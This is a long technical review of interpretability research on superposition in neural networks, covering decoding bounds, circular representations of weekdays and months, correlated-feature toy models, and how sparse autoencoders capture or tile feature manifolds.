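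The upper bound for linear decoding uses random vectors in d dimensions, with each entry either +1/√d or −1/√d. If d is large enough, every pair of vectors has an inner product below ε/k, where ε is the permitted error and k is the maximum number of active features. The active features then disturb any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. For 50 active features and an error of 0.5, each inner product must be below 0.01.

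The lower bound must hold for every choice of representation vectors and probes, even when the two differ. Garg and colleagues put the inner products in a table with one row per probe and one column per representation vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because activations have d dimensions, the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most d. Noga Alon showed that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some entry off the diagonal exceeds ε/k, and one feature interferes with the reading of another.

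One interfering pair does little harm. But Alon's result applies to any selection of about 5,000 of the million features, so every such selection contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then guarantees enough of these pairs that some probe picks up interference from at least 100 features. At least 50 of those push the reading in the same direction, so a text whose only active features are 50 of these gives the probe an error larger than ε.

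With these numbers, that argument works only for errors above 0.79, which is too large to tell whether a feature is on or off. A second theorem gives the same formula for on-off features that a probe reads with a threshold, and it holds for any k below √m (here 1,000). It also implies that a bias and a ReLU improve on linear probes by at most a constant factor.

That is compatible with the toy models, where ReLU made superposition worthwhile, because Garg and colleagues require success on every combination of features, and a ReLU decoder can do well on average without meeting that requirement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, two on-off features stored in opposite directions along one line. The best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder explains 95% when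 each feature is on 5% of the time, but it still fails whenever both are on, because they cancel.

### Typical combinations are much easier

With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between a feature and a probe is 1/64. If a text has 50 active features that all disturb the probe in the same direction, their overlaps add up to 0.78, but such a text may never occur. With random signs, the overlaps mostly cancel and leave about 0.11.

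Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a bound. If the directions are random and we fix the set of active features in advance, then

d = (2k/ε²) log(2m/p)

dimensions are enough for linear readings to stay within ε with probability 1 − p, in the absence of other noise. The square of k has gone. For a million features with 50 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the result is about 7,600.

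For readings that only need to land on the correct side of a threshold, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact requirement in the limit of many features:

d = k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))².

That gives about 3,200 dimensions, constants included. The quoted figure for nonlinear decoding of typical non-negative inputs is about 2k log(m/k), or 1,000. For typical inputs, linear reading therefore needs about three times as many dimensions as nonlinear decoding, a far smaller gap than the worst case suggests. Neurons that compute "both A and B are present" directly from the stored features need about 9,300 dimensions, by a similar formula.

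Real text lies somewhere between these cases. Related features tend to be active together and to have similar directions, so their interference is neither random nor the worst possible, and it sometimes helps. A model also isn't limited to a single linear reading. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can do iterative sparse decoding over several layers. A model that does this could pack features more densely than a probe or a standard sparse autoencoder can read.

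### Similar directions can still be readable

None of these bounds requires the representation vectors to be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues give an example in which they all point in almost the same direction. It starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ and two more unit vectors, a and b, that are orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ. Feature i gets the representation vector cᵢ + 3a and the probe cᵢ + 3b. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. But the probes are orthogonal to a and the representation vectors are orthogonal to b, so the inner product of probe i with representation vector j is just that of cᵢ with cⱼ, and the readings are as accurate as if cᵢ were both the representation vector and the probe.

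This matches a cluster, such as seven weekdays that share a large common component. A ring is harder, because linear probes can read the separate days exactly only if the days don't all lie in one plane. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and each day also has a component of length 0.2 in its own direction, at right angles to the plane and to the other days' directions. Neighbouring days still have a cosine similarity of 0.60, but a probe equal to five times Monday's own direction gives exactly 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day.

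Strongly correlated directions need longer probes, so limiting all the vectors to a length close to 1 rules them out. A longer probe also amplifies interference from the rest of the activation. A probe of length 5 amplifies it fivefold, and with random directions it takes 25 times as many dimensions to undo that. Neighbouring days that overlap strongly can still be read linearly, but the overlap can make the readings more sensitive to interference.

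### What seven days gain from sharing a plane

If the weekdays had their own dimensions, orthogonal to all other features, arranging them in a ring would take two dimensions instead of the seven needed to give each day its own. A model might reserve dimensions like this for a concept that comes up very often.

In superposition the saving almost disappears, because the formulas depend only on the logarithm of the number of stored features. Even if planes cut the total from 1,000,000 features to 900,000, k log(m/k) would fall only from 495 to 490. The number of active features matters far more, and here the plane has a slight disadvantage, because a position in a plane takes two numbers while a mention of Monday activates only one of seven separate features. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) covers nonlinear decoding of this kind, where values come in blocks that are active together.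 For K active blocks of J numbers out of N, the requirement is JK + K log(N/K), again without constants. With 50 active planes out of a million, that is about 595, compared with 495 for lines and 990 for a decoder that ignored the pairing.

The ring also tolerates less interference than separate directions do. A neuron that reads along Monday's direction gets 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Tuesday, so with a threshold halfway between, at 0.81, interference of 0.19 is enough to cause a mistake. With separate directions and a threshold of 0.5, a mistake takes interference of 0.5. The model could raise the ring's margin to 0.5 by making the ring 2.7 times larger, but each mention of a day would then disturb the readings of other features as much as seven ordinary active features do. For a flat ring of twelve months with the same margin, each mention of a month would disturb them as much as 56 ordinary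 features do. A ring that bends out of its plane, as the ones in real models do, can separate neighbours with less disturbance to other features.

The word counts in the training text explain the ring better than saved space does, at least in a wide model with sparse features. They also explain the order of the days.

### Two days in one activation

The more serious problem arises when one activation must represent two days. If Monday is (1, 0) and Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), their sum is (0.78, 0.97), which is 1.25 times Tuesday's position, (0.62, 0.78). The table shows the readings along each day's direction when Monday and Wednesday are both active.

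| Day | Seven directions | Circle | Neuron with threshold 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.78 | off |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1.25 | on |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0.78 | off |
| Thursday, Sunday | 0 | −0.28 | off |
| Friday, Saturday | 0 | −1.12 | off |

The only neuron that fires is the one for a day that isn't present. The result depends on how far apart the days are. When Monday and Tuesday are both present, their neurons each receive 1.62 and the others stay below the threshold, so the correct two fire. Monday and Thursday nearly cancel, so no neuron fires.

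If the vector's length can vary, as it does when length shows how strongly a feature is active, no decoder can distinguish Monday plus Wednesday from a strong Tuesday, because they are the same point. The compressed-sensing decoder would return Tuesday, since it minimizes total activation and 1.25 is less than 1 + 1. Its guarantee doesn't apply because it requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, and any three directions in a plane are dependent.

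Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if a sparse dictionary describes a model's activations exactly, and its features occur in all combinations, then no other equally efficient dictionary describes them exactly. The theorem does not settle whether the week is one feature or seven, because it requires the same independence condition, which seven days on a flat ring violate as soon as two features can be active at once. The days also rarely occur in all combinations.

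That last fact makes a shared plane workable. The token "Monday" doesn't also mean Wednesday, so the plane has to hold only one value at the name of a day. Values can collide at later tokens, where attention gathers information from several words. For example, Gupta and colleagues looked at the final full stop of a sentence about Monday or Wednesday and found that activations in Llama lined up with one of those two days, not with Tuesday, the day between them. In "two days from Monday is", the last token has to represent both the starting day and the answer. A model can keep them apart by using a different plane for each role, which takes two more dimensions.

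When months are arranged on a circle, the sum of the June and August vectors points in the direction of July. This would matter little for a token that summarizes "from June to August", since that range includes July, but it would be an error for one that summarizes "June and August".

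## Controlled experiments: superposition when features are correlated

Jake Mendel's objection to the superposition account starts from what it means to fully understand a model's activations at some layer. A researcher who does should be able to describe them well enough for a colleague to build an equivalent set from the description. In *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel imagines a researcher who relies on superposition alone. This researcher would list the features, perhaps 100 million of them, and explain that each activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present. For the directions of those vectors, the researcher would say that "any nearly orthogonal overcomplete basis will do", meaning any set of nearly orthogonal directions that outnumber the dimensions.

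A colleague who followed these instructions would have no reason to put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Sending the complete list of vectors would solve the problem, but Mendel rules this out because nobody understands what such a list contains.

Mendel gives other examples besides the days. Researchers often plot dictionary directions in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that keeps similar vectors close together. Related features end up side by side in these plots, whereas arbitrary directions would be scattered randomly. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one feature into several more specific ones with similar directions.

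Eric Michaud agreed in a reply that the picture of independent, nearly orthogonal directions is wrong. But he doubted that interesting shapes are everywhere, since only two of the roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters he had looked at clearly stood out. Mendel had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rings, arguing that two-dimensional shapes are the easiest to see, so finding some there suggests that there are more elsewhere.

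Another reader stated a version of the superposition hypothesis in which a feature's total overlap with all the others matters, regardless of which features contribute to it. The rings are inconsistent with this version because the days appear on them in order.

Mendel recommended studying small networks whose true features are known, because disputes about language models are hard to settle without them.

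### Correlation in the first toy models

Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlation affects which features overlap. Their networks tended to use orthogonal directions for features that occur together. When there wasn't enough room, the networks placed these features close together, and with even less room, they merged them. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

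In one experiment, six features were grouped into three pairs. The two features in each pair were always active together, but their values were unrelated. When the features were rarely active, the network arranged them in a hexagon, with the features of each pair next to each other. As the features became active more often, the network came to represent each pair with a single direction, which preserved the sum of the two values but not their difference.

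This experiment used pairs of features, which have no calendar order, so it could not produce one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that started from different random weights. When the features were uncorrelated, their arrangement varied from network to network. When they were correlated in pairs, only the angle within each pair stayed the same across networks. When correlations linked all the features, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, with the features in the same cyclic order.

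The researchers explain this by saying that features often active together move apart to avoid interference. This mechanism can't explain the order of the months in language models, because it would put January far from December.

### When interference helps

On a ring, June and August together raise the reading for July. This is not always an error, because a passage that mentions both probably mentions July too. Prieto and colleagues develop this idea in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues. Its output for feature i is

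x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other features j. To derive this, write the activation as x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … and take its inner product with wᵢ. The term |wᵢ|²xᵢ is the signal, and the sum is the interference.

If the features are independent, the interference contains no information about xᵢ, so the network does best to filter it out and keep |wᵢ|² close to 1.

Suppose "ski" and "snow" always appear in the same passages, and the network stores both at 0.71 along a single dimension. The squared lengths and the inner product are all 0.5. When both words are present, each word's reading is the sum of 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other's, which gives the correct value of 1. When neither is present, both readings are 0. The single dimension stores both features without error, and the network doesn't need ReLU.

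The same thing can happen on a ring. For example, the values of the twelve months, measured from their averages, might follow a smooth wave over the year, with 1 for July, 0.87 for June and August, 0 for April and October, and −1 for January. If the months' vectors are 30 degrees apart on a flat circle, each with a squared length of 1/6, July's own signal is 0.17 and interference from the other months adds 0.83, so the reading is exactly 1. The readings for the other months also match their values, wherever in the year the wave peaks.

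More generally, if the features vary in at most m independent ways, a linear autoencoder with m dimensions can reconstruct them exactly by projecting them onto their principal components. The interference on feature i is then (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ, a fixed fraction of the correct value. Features in real text vary in more than m independent ways, so some error remains, and a bias and ReLU can remove part of it.

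Sharing dimensions also allows smaller weights. Storing twelve months in separate dimensions takes vectors whose squared lengths add up to about 12, compared with 2 for the flat ring. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the ring.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) applies a similar distinction to sparse autoencoders. Its measure, "effective interference", accounts for how often features are active together as well as how much their directions overlap, so it can separate helpful from harmful interference. Autoencoders with constrained architectures reduced the overlap among features that were active together, while less constrained ones retained helpful contributions.

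### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with twelve on-off features, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a point in the year and made each month more likely to be present the closer it was to that point. With their default settings, the month at that point is present in about 95% of samples, its neighbours in 91%, months two steps away in 62% and months three steps away in 12%.

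A linear autoencoder kept the ring because it always learns the leading principal components. The version with ReLU also learned a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it instead stored the features as pairs of opposite directions, as in the original toy models. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. Data generated from a figure of eight and from a sphere gave similar results: the linear and ReLU networks agreed at two and three dimensions and diverged at higher dimensions.

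Six dimensions are just enough to represent the twelve months as six opposite pairs. Pairing months half a year apart would cause very little error here, because January and July, for example, appear together in only about 0.5% of samples. Correlated data therefore favours a ring only when there are too few dimensions for a better arrangement.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, the researchers used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each block became a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words it contained. They trained an autoencoder with a ReLU output on about 1.6 million such lists. The true features are known, since each one is the presence of a word, but their correlations come from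 real text.

January shares blocks with February and December more often than with August. The months already formed a circle when the researchers calculated principal components from the twelve month entries in the raw data, before training any network. The directions that a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder learned for the months also formed a circle, which waved up and down along a third component. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they appear with. A similar experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, produced a circle of weekdays.

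Prieto and colleagues tested whether recovering the months required the ReLU by training a linear decoder on the autoencoder's activations. The decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. No two months had orthogonal directions, so the months meet the paper's definition of linear superposition, in which features' directions overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them. In nonlinear superposition, only a nonlinear decoder can recover the features.

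The 98% is weaker evidence for helpful interference than it seems. Twelve exactly orthogonal directions would score 100%, and even the slightest overlap satisfies the other part of the definition. A flat ring would score much lower, so the months in the Wikipedia network must extend well beyond the plane of the circle, which shows only the part of their arrangement that varies most. Even in the artificial data, which the researchers generated from a ring, the best plane contains only about 65% of the variance.

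A block of text can also contain several months, whereas a single token names only one, so the months can't help to reconstruct one another in this way at that token. The researchers partly addressed the gap by training a small transformer to predict, at every position, which words had appeared so far. The transformer had 768 dimensions for 16,000 words, and it also arranged the months in a ring. But it was still trained to record which words were present, not to predict the next word.

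### "Beatles" and "Christmas"

Better evidence that interference helps comes from comparing a word's reading in context with its reading when it is the only word present. If interference were always harmful, the reading would be best when the word was alone. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, the network explained over half the variance on ordinary text but almost none when each word was alone. In 81% of the blocks containing "Beatles", the word's reading was closer to the correct value in context than alone.

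Suppose "Beatles" contributes 0.8 to its own reading, related words together contribute another 0.8, and the bias is −0.8. The reading is then 0 if only "Beatles" or only the related words are present, and 0.8 if all of them are. Interference from the related words helps the network detect "Beatles", while the bias and ReLU prevent a false positive when those words appear without it. However, the network misses "Beatles" in an unusual context.

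The reading for "Christmas" is only 0.2 when the word appears alone, and words such as "December" and "Day" raise it. If a block mentions every month, the months' effects on this reading nearly cancel out. Context improved the reading for "mbar", a unit of pressure, in every block.

Part of the improvement may come simply from the longer input, because the network learned its biases from blocks of many words and a single-word input is unlike anything in its training data. Comparing the real context with an unrelated one of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of related words. The contributions of particular words, such as "December" to "Christmas", are more convincing than the percentages.

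### Frequent words, rare words and weight decay

In an 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, using a recovery score of 0.5 as the threshold. The words in linear superposition were the most frequent ones. About 5,400 words were in neither group, probably because the network reconstructs them poorly.

Shi and colleagues measure superposition by the number of recoverable features per dimension. The network stores about 5.7 words per dimension in total, but a linear decoder can recover only 0.65 per dimension. The network therefore still depends on ReLU to store more features than it has dimensions. Helpful interference changes the feature directions and improves many of the readings, but it doesn't replace the filtering in the original account.

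The two categories also don't show which features benefit from interference. A frequent word can count as linear because it has a direction almost to itself, while "Beatles" depends on both its context and ReLU.

The network's word directions formed the kind of map that Mendel had described. With 200 dimensions, verbs, names and sports terms formed separate clusters, and the science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Even words that the network reconstructed with less than 30% of their variance explained were near related words. A feature's position among its neighbours can therefore be meaningful even when the network retains little information about whether the feature is present.

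Longer blocks of text had an effect similar to tighter compression. More words were active in each block, but fewer principal components accounted for most of the variation, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output.

### Presence and value

Correlations in the input can't explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition also learn circles, although no two numbers are correlated in their data because each pair occurs only once. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, and a linear function can recover it.

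One network was trained on addition modulo 113, and another was trained to predict which of eight compass directions one US city lies in from another. The second network received no information about the 1,000 cities other than these comparisons. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the rest, so the network had learned a map of the cities.

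The researchers then removed parts of the vectors that the networks had learned for numbers and cities. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| What remained | Compass directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the coordinates, or the sines and cosines | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything else | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but accounted for most of the network's performance. Removing directions gives stronger evidence than the linear decoder for the months. On Shi and colleagues' scale for grading claims about features, the decoder shows that the months are accessible, while removing directions tests whether a network uses them.

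The distinction also matters for the linear hypothesis. A ring of presence-coding features is compatible with one direction per feature. Prieto and colleagues argue that value-coding features, however, may conflict with linearity as Chris Olah defines it, where lengthening a vector only makes the feature stronger. But doubling a coordinate gives a different place, and doubling a cosine of 0.87 gives 1.74, which is not the cosine of any angle.

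### Which kind is the calendar circle?

Days spaced evenly on a circle fit the definitions of both presence-coding and value-coding, because linear functions can recover both the day and the cosine and sine of its angle. The circle in a language model therefore can't be classified from the definitions alone. Prieto and colleagues suggest that some features may be mixed. For example, part of a city's representation may encode its coordinates.

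One proposed test is whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. By that test, the calendar rings look like presence coding, which would also explain why GPT-2 has them even though it can't do calendar arithmetic. But a match can't rule out value coding here, because the order in which months appear together in text is also the order needed for arithmetic. A model could learn the ring from the text and then learn to use its angles for arithmetic.

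The patching experiments on Mistral and Llama resemble the second row of the table, because the models still used the right day when only its position on the ring remained. But a network could treat seven points as separate labels much more easily than 1,000 cities in two dimensions, so the same result is better evidence of value coding for cities than for days.

Two findings about Llama-3.1-8B are evidence against value coding. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating around the circle of months. Positions between weekdays also don't affect the time of day it predicts. The evidence so far suggests that later layers use the circle mostly to identify the day or month, although Llama might still use the angle to convert a sum back into a month.

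To test whether correlations or arithmetic shape the ring, researchers could train a small language model on text in which months appear together in alphabetical order, with April next to August, while arithmetic questions follow the calendar. If the ring only reflects correlations, it should be alphabetical. A ring in calendar order would show that the arithmetic had shaped it. The model might also learn both rings in different planes, and removing one plane at a time would then show which of them the arithmetic depends on.

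### Why doesn't the ring disappear in large models?

As Prieto and colleagues gave their Wikipedia autoencoders more dimensions, the ring of months faded. The months' directions became nearly orthogonal at a size where the Roman numerals from I to X still formed an ordered shape. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that a network with enough room tends to store correlated features separately. Yet rings still appear in language models with several thousand dimensions.

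Limited space can be only part of the reason language models arrange the months in a ring, even though they have far more than 10,000 features to store. The months lost their ring while the autoencoder was still too small to give every word its own dimension, probably because frequent words get space first. Month names are also frequent in a language model's training text, so they should be among the first to separate. Weight decay explains more, since language models are usually trained with it and it preserved clusters in wider autoencoders.

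The training task is probably more important. An autoencoder has to reconstruct exactly which words are present, so overlap between January and February causes errors whenever one appears without the other. With 10,000 dimensions, the best solution makes all the word vectors orthogonal. A language model has to predict what comes next, and January and February lead to many of the same predictions, so similar vectors remain useful however wide the model is. Word-embedding models differ from the autoencoder in the same way, because the word counts that their vectors must match already contain the ring, as Karkada and colleagues explain.

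The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Prieto and colleagues measured fading by the total overlap among the months' directions, but much of the evidence from language models consists of plots of the leading principal components. These plots can show a clear ring even when the vectors are almost orthogonal. Measuring the overlap among the months in language models that differ only in width would show whether their rings also fade.

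## Searches for other curved representations with sparse autoencoders

The search that revealed the circular representations of days and months found few other clear shapes. Either curved representations are rare in language models, or the search missed most of them. Researchers have since reported curves for many other concepts, but they usually chose the concept before looking at its activations. Sparse autoencoders can find curves for concepts that nobody chose in advance, provided the curves are recognisable in their dictionaries.

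### Numbers, line lengths and colours

The number helix in GPT-J is one of the best-documented cases. Besides patching in the helix for a different number, Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's dimensions from the activation, which damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But the model also stores information about numbers outside the helix. For multiplication by 1.5, patching in the helix raised the logit of the right answer by 5.2, while patching in the same number of principal components raised it by 6.7. The helix also did worse than the principal components on division by 5 and on solving x − a = 0.

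A second well-tested curve tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Source code and old emails often break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the breaks has to count characters, although it sees only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations at each character count. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, but the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variation.

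Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between using very long vectors and using many dimensions. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, some vectors would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, while giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve can also be rotated. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger, which makes their inner product large when the line is nearly full.

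There is strong evidence that the model uses this curve. When the researchers wrote a different count into the six dimensions, the model changed its prediction of whether the line would break. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The main evidence on colour comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study led by Goodfire. They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts that each contained the six-character code for a screen colour and ended "is for the color". The layer 19 activations formed a bowl, with hue varying around it. Steering from one hue to the next shifted the probabilities of the colour names smoothly. Colour itself is continuous, but the weekday experiments showed that smooth steering in a late layer is weak evidence that a representation is continuous.

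### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a spherical representation of the sky in seven open models. They used prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. To predict each object's position, they fitted a linear map from the leading principal components to positions on a sphere, using only the other objects.

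In every model but one, the predictions explained at most 65% to 85% of the variance, reaching those values at the best layers. The median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. In Mistral Large 2, the objects spread over a recognisable sphere at layer 66 of 88. The leading components contained no jump between neighbouring stars, so a flat star chart, which places some neighbours on opposite edges, would not explain this.

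Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the activations, so it is unclear what the sphere does in the models. The models contain much more accurate information about the sky than the sphere suggests. When asked directly for coordinates, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions.

### Position stored as size

All these shapes fit the broader linear hypothesis, in which activations are sums of concept representations, each in its own subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that violates even this broader hypothesis. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks represented each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence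 as the magnitude along that direction.

For example, let the symbol a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and let the network store the first symbol at full size and the second at a tenth. The four sequences of two symbols are then:

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) |
| ab | (1, 0.1) |
| ba | (0.1, 1) |
| bb | (0, 1.1) |

These points lie on a straight line in the order shown. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no linear probe with a threshold can tell whether it is a or b. The network can still recover both symbols by outputting the larger one first, subtracting it, and then decoding what remains.

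A ring of days does not have this problem, because a longer Monday vector still means Monday. A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct all four activations in the table from one element for a and one for b, and a researcher would probably misread the sizes of those elements as strength or confidence.

Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts by trying to replace symbols in a stored sequence. They tried to replace a random selection of symbols at once in the test for separate positions, and a single symbol in the other two tests. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

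| Dimensions | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbours | One direction at different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column alone does not establish a size-based code, because the method also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position. The case for a size-based code depends on the other two methods failing in the smallest networks. Such a code suits a list that the network reads back in order, but it gives no direct access to an item in the middle. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, but they did not test any transformers.

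### Three ways to store a ring in a dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is the sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. This assumption is close to the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, but it adds that the points of a feature lie on a particular curve or surface within its subspace. They reason with this model without claiming that real networks satisfy it.

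A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct such a manifold in three ways. These are easiest to see with the cone of days, where each day's activation is (1, 0.5 cos θ, 0.5 sin θ).

In the first, which they call capture, a small fixed group of elements spans the whole manifold. Three elements with directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −0.5, 0.87) and (1, −0.5, −0.87) can represent all the days. Monday is 0.67 of the first element plus 0.17 of each of the others, and Thursday is 0.03 of the first, 0.61 of the second and 0.36 of the third. All three elements are active for both days, and none of them represents a particular day.

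In the second, called shattering, each element covers its own small region. The dictionary has one element for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on, and only one is active at a time.

The third, dilution, mixes the two. An autoencoder might learn two nearly identical elements for each day, plus one for the weekend and one that responds weakly to every day. Each day then activates at least three elements, and the total of sixteen is much larger than the three that the cone requires.

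Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. All three arrangements can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which one a dictionary contains.

Capture incurs a larger training penalty than dedicated elements do. With all elements scaled to length 1, the captured Monday requires a total activation of 1.41, while a dedicated Monday element requires 1.12. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a full circle and found that covering it with more elements slightly reduced the total loss. The gains shrink quickly as elements are added. Rebuilding a circle of radius 1 exactly takes an average total activation of 1.27 with four evenly spaced elements, 1.07 with seven and 1.02 with fourteen.

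Tiling a surface takes many more elements than tiling a curve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates how many elements a standard autoencoder needs to represent one multi-dimensional feature. If only one element may be active at a time and the error must stay within a tenth of the radius, a circle takes 32 elements and a sphere about 400 or more.

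### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

To see which arrangement autoencoders learn, Bhalla and colleagues first made artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in randomly chosen subspaces, and made each activation by adding together points from four of these shapes. They then trained autoencoders with 512 elements, varying the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

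The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four elements could be active. With fewer, they split the shapes among unrelated groups of elements, and with many more, the shapes became diluted. Even at best, they probably captured the shapes only partially, because specifying points on four of these shapes takes about ten numbers on average. The test was also easier than the same task in a language model would be. The 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total, so they could all have fitted into 128 dimensions without superposition, although their random subspaces do overlap.

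For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 elements each. For each manifold, they picked the most useful elements one by one and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of elements that capture would need, which means the autoencoders had diluted the manifolds.

For calendar years, most autoencoders learned some elements that fire on years with the same last digit and others that indicate the decade. For days of the week, which element was strongest at a given point usually depended on the nearest day. The boundaries between days varied with the kind of autoencoder, so they do not show where the model itself separates the days.

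### Grouping elements by how they fire

If a dictionary spreads a manifold over many elements, researchers must identify which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped elements by the cosine similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is not enough because elements that capture a manifold can be nearly orthogonal, and elements that tile different parts of it need not be similar. The three capturing elements in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.25. With the cut-off of 0.5 used for Mistral, the search would have left them in separate clusters and shown no ring.

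Their alternative uses only whether each element is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1). They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ).

The number hₐ accounts for how often element a fires. The coupling Jₐᵦ measures the direct link between elements a and b once the model has accounted for all the others. With only two elements,

J = ¼ log [P(both on) P(both off) / (P(only a on) P(only b on))].

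Suppose each of two elements fires on 1% of tokens.

| How often both fire | J |
|---|---|
| 0.01%, as chance predicts | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1.32 |
| 0.001% | −0.58 |

Elements that capture a manifold fire together and have positive couplings, while elements that shatter it rarely fire together and have negative couplings. Diluted manifolds produce both kinds of coupling. The method therefore groups elements by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign. The elements for "Monday" and "Tuesday" can end up in the same group because they never fire together, which gives them a large negative coupling.

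Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare elements. Two unrelated elements that each fire on one token in 100,000 would fire together on only about one token in ten billion, so never seeing them together is weak evidence about whether they belong to the same ring.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five pairwise measures on nine autoencoder elements, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one element fires when another does, both separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, and its elements were chosen with the help of labels. Engels and colleagues had also tried grouping elements by joint firing, without finding more interesting clusters.

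The Ising method, applied to a whole dictionary without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, though the paper does not list the days of the week among them. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still describe grouping after training as "a workaround, not a solution", because elements that respond to several things blur the groups.

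### Reading and steering one element

A label for a single element may therefore describe only a small part of what the model represents. For example, an element that fires on every weekday may look too vague to be useful even though the ring depends on it. Different autoencoders also divide the same manifold differently. Individual elements matched poorly across the autoencoders trained on Llama, but the activations they produced on a given manifold had similar layouts. So a finding about a group of elements should apply to another autoencoder more often than a finding about a single element.

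Steering with one element can fail for the same reason. On a flat ring, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding a full-strength Thursday element to a Monday activation gives (0.10, 0.43). This point is less than half as far from the centre as any day, and its direction is midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. To reach Thursday, an experimenter has to remove Monday as well. If three elements capture the days, moving from Monday to Thursday means changing all three at once, from 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 to 0.03, 0.61 and 0.36.

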